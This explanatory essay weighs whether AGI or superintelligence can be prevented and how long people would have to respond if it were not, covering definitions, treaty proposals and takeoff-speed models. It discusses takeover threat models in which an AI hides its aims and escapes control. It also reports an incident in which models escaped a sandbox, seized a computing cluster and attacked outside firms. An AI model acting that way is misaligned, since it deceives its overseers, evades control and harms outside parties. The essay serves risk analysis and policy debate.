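# Preventing AGI: is it feasible, and would there be time to respond if it failed?

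## What would it mean to prevent AGI, and what is the alternative?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do roughly all the cognitive work that people can. Superintelligence (ASI) is AI far more capable than the best humans in practically every field. The leading AI companies are trying to build such systems. Some researchers and politicians want governments to stop this work before it succeeds, because a dangerous system might leave people too little time to react. Others think that nobody can stop it, and that effort should go into slowing it down, building safeguards and preparing for emergencies.

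Prevention means stopping a class of AI system from being built, temporarily or permanently. Countermeasures limit or reverse the harm once a dangerous system exists. How much they can achieve depends on the response window, the time between the first usable sign of danger and the point after which action no longer works. The length of this window depends on how fast takeoff is, where takeoff is the period in which AI goes from about human level to far beyond it. Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, called a takeoff "hard" if it happens too fast for any outside observer to stop. If takeoff is hard, countermeasures that start after AGI arrives are close to useless, which leaves mainly prevention.

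### How companies make a frontier model

A frontier model is among the most capable AI models of its time. Engineers train it rather than program it line by line. They feed an enormous amount of text and other data into a very large network of adjustable numbers, and an automatic procedure corrects the numbers whenever the network predicts the data badly. The trained model can write, calculate and program, but its makers know little about how it does so. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, cited in Persuasion an estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that people understand maybe three percent of what happens inside AI models.

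The method took over after 2017 for two reasons, according to Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark in Burry, Clark and colleagues' *The AI revolution is here. Will the economy survive the transition?* A network design called the transformer made training on huge datasets much more efficient, and researchers found "scaling laws", which relate a model's capabilities to the data and compute used to train it. Compute is the computing power used to train or run AI, and engineers measure it in chips or in FLOP, single arithmetic operations. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, was the first model trained with more than 10²⁵ (ten trillion trillion) FLOP. By 2025 there were about 30 such models, according to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* of a draft treaty on superintelligence. The institute, known as MIRI, is a Berkeley group that has worked on the dangers of AI for decades.

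Most of that compute comes from specialized chips. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI give 2025 figures in *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A common AI chip cost around $30,000, the largest data centers held hundreds of thousands of chips, and training one of the most powerful models on them took months. Costs have kept rising. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) says that a cutting-edge model costs billions of dollars and that only five companies can spend that much. It estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has grown a thousandfold since the start of 2022.

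The other ingredients are algorithms and the people who improve them. A better algorithm gets more capability out of the same chips. For example, one design activates only part of the network for each word. Yudkowsky and Soares guess that hundreds or low thousands of people have the skills for this work, though they say the true figure could be much higher. AI systems now do some of this research. If AI builds better AI, which then builds better AI in turn, the process is called recursive self-improvement (RSI), or "full" RSI when no human takes part.

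Training a model takes far more hardware than running one, and anyone who has a finished model can copy it. Prevention can therefore target a large, conspicuous industrial process, while countermeasures may have to deal with a file that fits on ordinary storage and runs on a modest number of chips.

### Where AGI begins

A law against AGI would need to define it, and the field has not agreed on a definition. Even two of Google DeepMind's founders define it differently. Demis Hassabis, the company's chief executive, said at Davos in January 2026 that AGI must show all the cognitive capabilities humans have, "and I mean all" (Marcus, *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, 2026). For Hassabis, the system would have to come up with a new theory of physics, as Einstein did with general relativity, or a new genre of art, not just solve a hard equation. He would also require physical skill.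 A month later he proposed an "Einstein Test" as the benchmark (The Asia Business Daily, *DeepMind CEO*, 2026).

Shane Legg uses a scale instead. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* reports that he defines "minimal AGI" as an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. "Full AGI" covers the whole human range, including new scientific theories and symphonies, and Legg expects it three to six years after minimal AGI. Superintelligence lies beyond that. Hassabis's AGI is therefore roughly Legg's full AGI, and a regulator who used the wrong definition could misjudge the timing by about five years.

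*A Definition of AGI* offers another definition, which requires the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides these into ten domains, including reasoning, memory and perception, and tests them with adapted human psychometric batteries. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5, a 2025 model, scored 57%, with very weak long-term memory storage. Executives at Nvidia and OpenAI, using looser definitions, have claimed that AGI is already here. Legg called that premature, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*. Whether a ban on AGI would come years early or too late therefore depends on the definition.

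This is one reason why most proposals of 2025 and 2026 target superintelligence, or full RSI as the most likely route to it. The other reason is political. Roughly human-level AI is useful, and countries do not want to give it up while their rivals keep it. But a machine that could overpower every government is in nobody's interest, which gives countries a basis for a treaty. MIRI's draft therefore forbids superintelligence but allows narrow uses such as medical diagnosis.

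Banning superintelligence instead of AGI does not solve the threshold problem, because nobody knows how much compute, or which algorithm, would make a model dangerous. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft agreement by MIRI's governance team, therefore proposes conservative limits. It would prohibit any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a tenth of the compute used to train GPT-4, and would extend controls from training to running models once AI can substantially automate AI development. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that, with unknown thresholds, preventing superintelligence for decades essentially amounts to stopping AI research and development entirely. A ban on superintelligence with limits like these would also prevent AGI on any demanding definition.

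The same overlap appears in American legislation. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders became the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). The bill's summary, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Nearly everyone else calls a system that merely matches people AGI, so the bill, read literally, would ban AGI.

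### Four strategies

A permanent ban would forbid a class of AI system. A conditional halt would stop frontier capabilities from advancing until some condition is met, though existing systems may stay in use. Pacing would only slow the advance. The remaining strategy is to keep building while preparing countermeasures, such as plans for shutting down a system that escapes control.

The first two are easy to confuse because both begin with a prohibition, but they rest on different beliefs. Someone who wants a permanent ban thinks that superintelligence will never be safe enough, or that humanity should not want it even if it were. Supporters of a conditional halt may want superintelligence eventually. MIRI's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) supports a conditional halt, calling for a global one, "potentially lasting decades", to allow as much time as safe development needs. The AI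 pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio also belong in this group. In 2025 they backed a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence that would end only with broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. A draft bill from the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders (2026) quotes that statement next to a much smaller request, the 2023 open letter that asked for a pause of at least six months on training anything more powerful than GPT-4.

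Pacing has more support inside the companies. Amodei has called for slowing the release of frontier models without pausing it. Clark reported in 2026 that about 1,337 employees of the major Western labs had asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The employees asked only for the ability to slow down, which is much less than asking for a slowdown.

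Governments can combine these strategies, and most serious plans do. The Sanders bill would permanently ban superintelligence, pause advanced AI until a new federal agency has rules in place, and, as a countermeasure, require that agency to supervise the destruction of any superintelligence that someone builds anyway. In *AI 2040*, a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, the United States and China agree in 2029 to hold off superintelligence until 2040 while dozens of companies scale up slowly and in public. This combines prevention of superintelligence with pacing of less capable systems. In 2025, MIRI's researchers saw too little political will for a halt, so they asked governments first to preserve the option by building an "Off Switch", the capacity to stop frontier development on short notice. A government could build one while its companies continue to develop AI as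 before.

The main disagreement is over whether to rely on a halt or on rapid response. The same MIRI researchers support measures for responding rapidly to rogue AI systems, but consider them insufficient alone. Someone who expects a slow takeoff could reasonably rely mainly on rapid response and keep a halt as the backup plan. How long a halt should last is also debatable. MIRI's team granted that a pause of five years, for example, might substantially reduce the risk compared with the present race, but might also be too short.

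### How much time prevention may have

Forecasts made in late 2026 put AGI anywhere from next year to the 2040s, partly because forecasters define it differently. Hassabis has one of the strictest definitions but gave one of the earlier dates. In October 2026 he told *The Wall Street Journal Magazine* that AGI was two to three years away, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). In December 2025 he had said five to ten years. Legg said in September that he remained comfortable with a 50% chance of minimal AGI by 2028. If full AGI follows three to six years after that, as he estimates, it would arrive in the early 2030s, some years later than Hassabis expects.

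In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel restated a forecast of superintelligence by 2030. The original essay, as quoted in The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI's Next Leap*, predicted that AI will be "at least as good as the best human experts in every field". That is close to what Hassabis calls AGI, so the two forecasts are nearly the same, though they seem to concern different systems. Patel also expects AI to equal the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months, according to Buntz's *As AI bubble talk grows, Dwarkesh Patel predicts recursive self-improvement*.

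Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is more skeptical. In a conversation that Patel (2026) published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil put the chance at around 20% that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2040*, put the chance of such an explosion above 50% and thought it slightly more likely than not that AI would fully automate AI research in 2027. They differ mainly over whether AI can keep improving itself on a fixed stock of chips.

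The exact years in these forecasts are not very reliable. Hassabis's estimate shrank by more than half in ten months, and he has acknowledged that some of his urgent language was meant to make governments pay attention. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the field's methods, expects no AGI this decade. In *AI #194*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thought many people had shortened their forecasts too far that November, and advised readers to prepare both for upheaval in 2027 and for a mostly normal-looking 2029.

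Even Erdil's skeptical forecast implies about a one in five chance that a treaty taking effect in 2029 would come after the explosion. Kokotajlo's forecast makes that more likely than not. Waiting for clearer evidence is also risky. Sotala and Yampolskiy report that the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Joel Pitt worried governments might act only after an "AGI Sputnik", an achievement that makes the possibility of AGI obvious to everyone. Human-level AGI might then arrive before diplomats could negotiate a treaty.

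### Where the question comes from

In 1863 the novelist Samuel Butler wrote that "war to the death should be instantly proclaimed" against machines, and in 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy proposed "relinquishment", the deliberate abandonment of some research in AI, genetics and nanotechnology. Most later writers rejected the broad version. The inventor Ray Kurzweil would give up only particular dangerous applications, and the sociologist James Hughes argued that a banned technology moves to another country. When Sotala and Yampolskiy surveyed the proposals, at a time when many authors still placed AGI twenty to a hundred years away, they found no comparable general-purpose technology that humanity had permanently given up, and did not consider relinquishment viable. Sotala was then at MIRI, whose leading figures, Yudkowsky and Soares, called for such a halt in their 2025 book. Several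 authors in the survey thought that AGI would need much less infrastructure than nuclear weapons and would be easy to develop in secret, but by 2025 a cutting-edge model took more than 100,000 specialized chips, which only a few firms could make. The writer Gwern Branwen had already pointed to chip factories as an easy target for regulation, and Yudkowsky and Soares based their plan on that bottleneck. They also warned that it would not last, because better algorithms keep reducing the number of chips that a dangerous model needs.

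## Why might there be little time to respond after AGI exists?

The case for prevention depends heavily on the claim that people would respond to a dangerous AGI too late. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the best-known argument for this claim in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and Yudkowsky has defended a more extreme version. It has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Soon after AI reaches about human level, it may improve or copy itself very quickly.
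2. A system with harmful aims may hide them until it is strong enough to act on them.
3. Once it acts, it may gain an advantage over humanity that nobody can reverse.
4. Companies and governments need longer than this to notice the danger, agree on a response and carry it out.
5. Therefore a response that begins only after AGI exists will probably fail.

Three of the premises say only "may", so "probably" in the conclusion is too strong unless each of those possibilities is itself likely.

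### Calculating the response window

Let H be the time from the moment a dangerous system exists to the moment it does irreversible harm. People need some time D to detect the danger, C to choose a response and A to carry it out. The response window W is then

W = H − (D + C + A)

The first usable sign of danger comes at time D. To succeed, people must start deciding how to respond at least C + A before the harm. W is the time from D to that deadline. If W is negative, the response comes too late even if nobody delays.

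To use invented numbers, suppose a system could do irreversible harm 90 days after its developer finishes it. The developer takes 40 days to notice that something is wrong, governments take 30 days to agree on a shutdown, and engineers take 35 days to find and switch off every copy. The response takes 105 days in total, so W is −15 days. If governments had agreed on a plan beforehand and needed only 5 days to decide, W would be +10 days. If the harm took two years, W would be +625 days even without that plan. If it took three days, governments would not have time to agree, and only an automatic or already authorized shutdown could work.

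D can also be negative, if a weaker system reveals the same danger before the dangerous one exists. If that happened 60 days before, the unprepared governments would have 85 days to spare instead of being 15 days late. Much of the dispute over the response window is about whether such a warning will come and whether anyone will act on it.

### How fast could a system get out of reach?

Bostrom classified takeoffs by how long they last. The times below follow *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the book.

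| Takeoff | Duration | What people could do |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | Decades or centuries | Build new institutions and adapt as the technology develops |
| Moderate | Months or years | Respond, but mostly with the laws, agencies and tools they already have |
| Fast | Minutes to days | Rely on preparations made beforehand |

*Superintelligence* (2020), a reader's summary of Bostrom's chapter, quotes him on a fast takeoff: "Nobody need even notice anything unusual before the game is already lost." Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff was likely but did not rule out a slow one.

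The reasoning starts from a simple equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard it is to improve the system with a given effort. Bostrom expected optimization power to rise once AI reached human level, because success would attract money and researchers. Later the system would reach "crossover", the point where its own work drives most of its further improvement, and each gain would then increase the effort behind the next one. Recalcitrance might meanwhile stay low, since a project could buy more hardware and a machine that reads very fast could learn from the whole internet.

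The guide's author did not find this convincing, because developers would probably have used the extra hardware and the internet's text before their AI reached human level. Companies already use both on a huge scale, which supports the objection. The guide also illustrates how far an ordinary company is from crossover. If Google made its search engine 10% faster, and its staff spent about 0.5% of their working hours searching, Google would save only 0.05% of its work time. An AI company that hands its research to its own models is in a very different position, but measurements are needed to tell how much faster this makes it.

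Bostrom also argued that the gap between a dull person and Einstein is small on the full scale of possible intelligence, so AI might cross it quickly. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* objects that even a small gap could take a long time to cross, because each step could be difficult to engineer.

Another objection, made in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026), is that a superintelligence that needs new physical technology must test its ideas in the world. Passive observation leaves many hypotheses open, and telling them apart takes special equipment and time, however intelligent the AI is. Anyone who predicts a takeover by newly invented nanotechnology within days therefore has to explain how the AI would finish the experiments that quickly.

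The objection is much weaker against a system that uses existing technology. Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, describe an incident in July 2026 in which unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a sandbox, a closed testing environment. The models took over an OpenAI computing cluster and attacked outside organizations, including the AI company Hugging Face. They did this by exploiting software flaws, which required no new physics. Copying a model to another data center does not require a laboratory either.

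So the claim that a takeoff could happen within minutes or hours looks hard to defend, at least if the takeoff depends on inventing new machines. But a slower takeoff could also leave too little time to respond. In the hypothetical example, the system had 90 days, which is a moderate takeoff by Bostrom's definition, and the response still came too late.

### Would a dangerous system show its aims?

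A weak system that reveals harmful aims gives its developers a reason to retrain it or shut it down, so whatever those aims are, it will do better by waiting until it is stronger. *Superintelligence 8* summarizes Bostrom's takeover scenario, which includes a stage of "covert preparation" before the AI acts openly. During this stage, the AI makes a long-term plan, pretends to be nice and escapes from human control if it needs to.

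Paul Christiano, who researches alignment (making an AI system's aims match what people intend), doubts part of this. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), a reply to Yudkowsky, he argues that because companies constantly train AI to do impressive things, training would weed out systems that hold back their abilities. Before any AI could invent a decisive weapon, therefore, people would have seen one do something slightly less impressive.

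This is a good reason to expect that developers will see what a model can do, but they may still not see its aims. Christiano accepts that, at some level of ability, models with very different motivations would all perform well in training, because good performance preserves their influence. A developer could therefore know exactly how capable a model is without knowing what it would do if it had the chance to escape.

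In a 2021 exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky argued that weaker AIs might not reveal the danger. He imagined an AI that could hide 95% of the meaning of its actions from its operators. That AI would do nothing suspicious, to avoid getting caught, while one that could hide everything would strike. The weaker AI would exist first, perhaps by only two hours, but its operators would see only good behavior.

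The July incident partly contradicts both views. According to Fist and Khan, the models exchanged hundreds of thousands of messages and shared ways of breaking into software before they escaped, and OpenAI did not stop them in time to protect outsiders, which shows poor detection. But unlike the AI Yudkowsky describes, these models acted before success was certain, and their failure to stay hidden gave everyone a warning. One incident does not show that more capable models will be equally careless.

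### Why the first critical attempt matters

Engineers usually make a technology safe by watching it fail and fixing it. Yudkowsky argues that this stops working once an AI system is capable enough to kill everyone if its aims are wrong. Its alignment has to be right the first time people run such a system (the "first critical try"), because nobody would be left to correct it after a failure.

Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky that the first critical try at alignment has to succeed. But he thinks Yudkowsky often treats this as if it meant that people can learn nothing useful from earlier failures. Researchers can study deception in weaker models, build small examples of alignment failures and test their methods on them. Christiano worries that companies can probably build valuable products without solving alignment, so they won't have to solve it before they go on to more powerful systems.

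The two are also closer on irreversibility than their long dispute suggests. Christiano thinks there is a good chance that an AI catastrophe would look like an abrupt "coup", in which AI systems permanently disempower people who have little opportunity to resist. He thinks it very unlikely that a single AI would have astonishing new technology in an otherwise ordinary world, because he expects that other AI would already have transformed research, or killed people in more mundane ways, by the time such a system existed.

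Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that a slow takeoff would give rival projects time to catch up, so the world would depend less on the good behavior of any single system. They did not think having many competing AGIs was clearly better overall. Rival systems help against one rogue system, but much less if the systems cooperate with each other, as the OpenAI models did.

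### Slow institutions

According to Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), an intelligence explosion would force governments to make lasting decisions far faster than their institutions can handle, with no time for long deliberation or slow trial and error.

Yudkowsky and Christiano both cite COVID-19 as evidence of how humanity might respond. Yudkowsky noted that scientists could design a vaccine in a day and that most of the remaining delay was bureaucratic. Rich countries did not rush to build more vaccine factories once they had most of their own supply. In 2019, Christiano thought humanity had about an even chance of rising to a new challenge with very high stakes, but the pandemic lowered his estimate.

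Fist and Khan report that companies use their best models internally for weeks to months before releasing them, so outsiders may start looking for danger long after it appears. They also warn that if AI progress became frighteningly fast, public pressure could lead politicians to pass badly designed laws.

Still, this is the premise people can do most to change. Governments can make D, C and A smaller by requiring companies to report dangerous behavior, deciding in advance who may order a shutdown, and practicing shutdowns. They cannot easily change how fast an AI improves after it escapes.

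### Would gradual progress give enough warning?

Christiano expects a warning mainly for economic reasons. In the 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, against roughly 3% now, an increase that would be hard to miss. Christiano argued that before anyone built an incredibly powerful AI, less powerful ones would already have changed the economy, warfare and research.

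Christiano called this a "slow" takeoff, but it is moderate in Bostrom's terms. Christiano expects the world to go from feeling a large impact of AI to being unrecognizable within years rather than decades, and sees a real chance that it takes only months. *Davidson on takeoff speeds* makes the same point with Mount Everest, whose slope is continuous but steep. In the economic model it discusses, AI goes from 20% of human jobs to all of them in about three years.

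Yudkowsky replies that a predecessor with 95% of the technology may have less than 10% of the effect. Chimpanzees have most of the brain machinery of humans, but they have made no progress toward reaching the Moon. Regulation and reluctance to use it could also keep weaker AI from affecting the economy much. He therefore expected economic growth to look ordinary until the day AI kills everyone.

Christiano responds to the chimpanzee example by arguing that evolution was not trying to make chimpanzees useful, whereas companies try to make every model useful. This seems right about AI so far. Companies have released a long series of improving models, people have seen dangerous abilities grow, and many of the companies' employees are worried enough to want a way to slow down. But a final jump could still follow. A comment on *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* describes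 gradual, predictable improvement up to the level of an independent AI researcher, then a leap to superintelligence unless somebody interrupts it.

Earlier warnings would be very valuable if people acted on them. Cotton-Barratt and Ord estimated that safety research could become several times more useful once researchers knew what kind of AI they faced, and that widespread concern might multiply the total amount of work by hundreds. But people may get used to the warnings. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* suggests that people would probably halt a project with an obvious, well-argued risk of a sudden takeoff, while researchers facing a gradual one may take each small step without examining it. Christiano expects no "fire alarm" that produces a consensus before the danger is serious. *Nice ish smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades* argues that even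 in a smooth takeoff, people would still have to solve hard alignment problems early on.

### Would people and organizations slow AI down?

Christiano expects change to be continuous but very fast. Others expect something outside the AI to limit how fast change happens. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) calls this the bottleneck view and treats it as a separate position, because it implies that people would have years to observe progress and adapt.

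Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, consider advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think that human and organizational change will determine how soon its effects appear. In medicine, for example, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. An earlier essay, Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), predicted that transformative effects would take decades and called the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent. It warned that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology.

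In their 2026 position, Kapoor and colleagues allow more for the possibility of surprise. They take recursive self-improvement seriously and want to test for it regularly, so that society gets early warnings. They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want defenses that work whether or not each model is safe. They call society's resilience the most neglected of these defenses.

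Their argument is strong for benefits, which usually need cooperation. A hospital has to adopt a new treatment and a regulator has to approve it, but an attacker needs neither adoption nor approval. Fist and Khan give engineered viruses as a case where AI could help attackers more than defenders, because developing and distributing protection takes time. Slow organizations can therefore shorten the time to respond, because they delay vaccines and security updates but not the attack. They lengthen it only where a dangerous AI depends on them, for instance if it needs factories, laboratories or large numbers of new chips. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a catalog of arguments about AI risk, includes the hope that society would have time to respond because specialized computing infrastructure takes years to build, which would keep an AGI from spreading across the world quickly.

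### What if AGI has no birthday?

The same catalog includes the view that advanced AI will come from a gradual process guided by people rather than a sudden event. AI already exceeds people at some tasks and fails at others, and there are several competing definitions of AGI, so people may never agree on the day it began to exist. In many versions of the takeoff model discussed in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, AI transforms the world substantially before it reaches full human-level ability.

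H should therefore start when a system first becomes able to cause irreversible harm, rather than when AGI exists, because that ability could come before a system meets a demanding definition of AGI. For example, a model that is excellent at designing viruses but can't do ordinary office work might be able to cause such harm. The argument that there may be little time to respond still holds with this starting point. But an emergency plan or a ban that takes effect only when experts declare that AGI has arrived could come too late.

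### Does a short window mean that prevention is the answer?

Let p be the chance that prevention holds, d the chance that the system is dangerous if someone builds it, and q the chance that a response to a dangerous system works. Catastrophe happens only if prevention fails, the system is dangerous and the response fails:

Risk = (1 − p) · d · (1 − q)

If p = 0.1, d = 0.5 and q = 0.2, which are again invented values, the risk is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.36. Raising p by ten percentage points reduces the risk to 0.32, while raising q by ten points instead reduces it to 0.315. If both improvements cost the same, money spent on the response reduces the risk slightly more.

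If the window is so short that q is only 0.02, the risk rises to 0.441. Raising p by ten points lowers it to 0.392, and raising q by ten points lowers it to 0.396, so prevention is now slightly better. When q is lower, failed prevention leads to catastrophe more often, so each point of p reduces the risk more. Raising q by ten points would probably also be harder when there are only days to respond.

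But the formula does not account for how much effort it takes to raise p. If the same effort raised q by ten points but p by only two, working on the response would still reduce the risk more, even with the short window, to 0.396 rather than about 0.431. In the original example, safety research that reduced d by ten points would lower the risk to 0.288, more than either of the other improvements. Such research is done before the system exists, so it needs no response window. This fits Cotton-Barratt and Ord's advice to direct safety research at fast takeoffs while using policy to make a slow one more likely.

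The three numbers also affect each other. An "Off Switch" like the one MIRI proposed could raise both p and q, because it would help enforce a halt and might help contain an escaped system.

A short window therefore makes prevention more valuable but no easier, so someone could accept all four premises and still put p near zero. Christiano, who accepts much of the argument about speed and irreversibility, calls not building powerful AI a difficult policy problem. It would take a kind of international coordination that has often failed even when the stakes were clear and countries had much less reason to cheat. The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* is more hopeful, but only about a halt that begins soon.

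## How fast could AI progress once AI does AI research?

The length of a takeoff depends mostly on what happens when AI takes over AI research. Bostrom's equation for this had no numbers, but forecasters have since supplied some. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published data on how much their models speed up their own work.

### The feedback loop

To improve a frontier model, researchers think of a change, such as a new training method. Engineers implement it and test it on small models. Someone then has to judge whether the results mean anything, and if they do, the company includes the change in its next large training run. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), the company's model Claude can match or outperform skilled people at running a well-specified experiment, but it is still much worse at choosing goals.

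If AI did all of this work, the loop would run as follows:

1. AI systems do research.
2. The research improves the software, so the same chips produce a more capable model or run an equally capable one more cheaply.
3. The company replaces its AI researchers with better ones, or runs more copies of them.
4. The new workforce does more research than the old one did, and the loop starts again.

None of these steps needs a new chip. Chip factories take years to build, but a company can install better software as soon as it is ready. Researchers call a fast version of this loop a "software intelligence explosion".

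The research group Forethought points out that a positive feedback loop like this leads to accelerating growth only under certain conditions. Each improvement gives the company a better workforce, but it also uses up one of the easier ideas, so the next improvement takes more work to find.

### A simple growth model

Let r be the number of times software efficiency doubles whenever the total research effort so far doubles. If r is 2, doubling that total makes the software four times as efficient. Suppose AI does all the research, the number of chips stays fixed, and doubling software efficiency lets the company run twice as many AI researchers.

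Each doubling of the software then has two effects. The next doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last one, because ideas are getting harder to find. But the workforce now does research twice as fast. So each doubling takes

2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. For r = 0.7, the exponent is 1/0.7 − 1 = 0.43, and 2^0.43 is about 1.35. Each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, and progress slows down. For r = 1.2, the factor is about 0.89, so progress accelerates gently. For r = 2, it is about 0.71. The dividing line is r = 1, where every doubling takes equally long.

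The first doubling in the table takes six months, a figure chosen only for illustration. Ten doublings would make the software about a thousand times as efficient.

| r | Each doubling, compared with the one before | Fifth doubling | Ten doublings in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 35% longer | 20 months | 27 years |
| 1 | Equally long | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 3.8 months | 3.1 years |
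| 2 | 29% shorter | 1.5 months | 20 months |

A modest change in r therefore makes the difference between a few years and a generation. When r is above 1, the formula also predicts infinitely many doublings in a finite time, about 20.5 months for r = 2. That is impossible because software must have some maximum efficiency. As researchers approach that maximum, r has to fall, so the formula can describe only the early part of an explosion.

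The starting speed matters too. If a company could suddenly run so many AI researchers that the first doubling took one month, five doublings would take about ten months even with r = 0.7, where progress slows over time. With r = 2, where progress accelerates, five doublings would take about 17 months if the first took six. So a slowing loop can stay ahead of an accelerating one for quite a while, and it could do a lot of damage in that time.

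### Would AI researchers run out of chips?

The formula treats researchers as the only input to research. But companies test most ideas by training models, which takes chips. If a company went from a thousand researchers to a million without buying more chips, they would wait a very long time to run their experiments. Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about how much this would matter.

Having a fixed number of chips could matter a great deal. Suppose that, with chips fixed, doubling the workforce multiplies research output by only 2^a, where a is between 0 and 1. Each software doubling then takes 2^(1/r − a) times as long as the previous one. If a = 0.5, a workforce four times as large gets only twice as much done. With r = 1.2, the factor becomes 2^(0.83 − 0.5), or about 1.26, so each doubling takes longer than the last and the explosion dies out. Even with r = 2, the doubling time only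 stays constant. Doublings get faster only if r is greater than 1/a.

One reply is that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, as they have historically for both small experiments and full training runs. If every doubling of software efficiency also doubled the number of useful experiments the same chips could run, this would restore the lost part of the exponent, and the original formula would hold again. This depends on how well experiments that use little compute predict the behavior of large models. If a company can trust a result only after a full-scale training run, experiments would still have to wait for chips.

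Another reply is that good researchers need fewer experiments because they know which ones to run and what to learn from the results. People in the field call this skill "research taste." An AI with better taste than any person would get more research out of each chip. The forecaster Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project adds that a company with vast amounts of AI labor could move to research that needs less compute.

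Nobody has a good enough measurement of a to settle this. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill of the research group Epoch AI argue that the debate over an intelligence explosion rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realize, and that experiments are now the best way to make progress on it. That seems right, because some values of r and a that nobody can rule out give an explosion, and others give a slowdown.

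### Estimates of the takeoff

Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth argued in 2025 that full automation of AI research could set off a software intelligence explosion. Davidson and Tom Houlden then estimated how large it would be. They put the chance at about 60% that it would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and at about 20% that it would compress more than ten years, according to Forethought's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*

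These estimates start from the moment when AI can do all AI research. A "year of progress" means as much progress as chips and software together produced in a recent year. In the explosion, software alone would have to produce that much, and new chips would add to it. For a sense of scale, Anthropic reports that in March 2024 its best model could complete software tasks that take a person about four minutes. Two years later, the figure was 12 hours. Three years of progress would be a larger jump. But Davidson and Houlden's estimate leaves about a 40% chance of three years' progress or less, which a well-prepared government might be able to handle.

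The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) simulates many possible futures under different assumptions and divides each into stages. The first is an automated coder, which can replace a company's entire coding staff. Next is a superhuman AI researcher, which makes the human researchers obsolete as well. The forecasters define the last stage, superintelligence, as AI that exceeds the best humans by twice as much as the best humans exceed the median professional, in virtually all cognitive tasks.

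Unlike the simple formula, these simulations include a limited supply of compute for experiments, which grows over time. To see whether progress would accelerate without that growth, the forecasters looked at improvements in research taste alone. In the median case, each doubling of AI's contribution to research speed took 20% longer than the one before. Doublings got faster in 38% of the simulations, and in 17% each one took less than 70% as long as the last. The units differ from those of the simple formula, but doublings that each take 20% longer than the last would correspond to an r of about 0.8, and doublings that each take 70% as long would correspond to an r of about 2.

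With Lifland's parameters, 26% of the simulations went from an automated coder to superintelligence in less than a year, and 43% did so in less than three. Lifland raised these figures to 30% and 60% in a personal forecast, which leaves a 40% chance that the takeoff lasts more than three years or stalls. Lifland made this adjustment partly because the simulations leave out AI's effect on chip production and the wider economy. Kokotajlo, who used different parameters, also shifted some probability toward faster takeoffs.

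The two sets of estimates measure different things but broadly agree. Davidson and Houlden estimate how much progress could happen in a year, while the AI Futures Project estimates how long it would take to reach a particular level, starting from an earlier point. In both, a takeoff of less than a year is a serious possibility but far from certain.

Neither deserves much confidence. The AI Futures Project bases only some of its model's parameters on data and sets the rest by intuition, and Kokotajlo trusts the model less on takeoff speed than on the date when automation arrives. Even that date is very uncertain. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), which uses 8 parameters instead of 33, notes that changing one parameter in the larger model could move the arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. That parameter governs whether the length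 of tasks AI can do grows faster than exponentially.

### How much research does AI do already?

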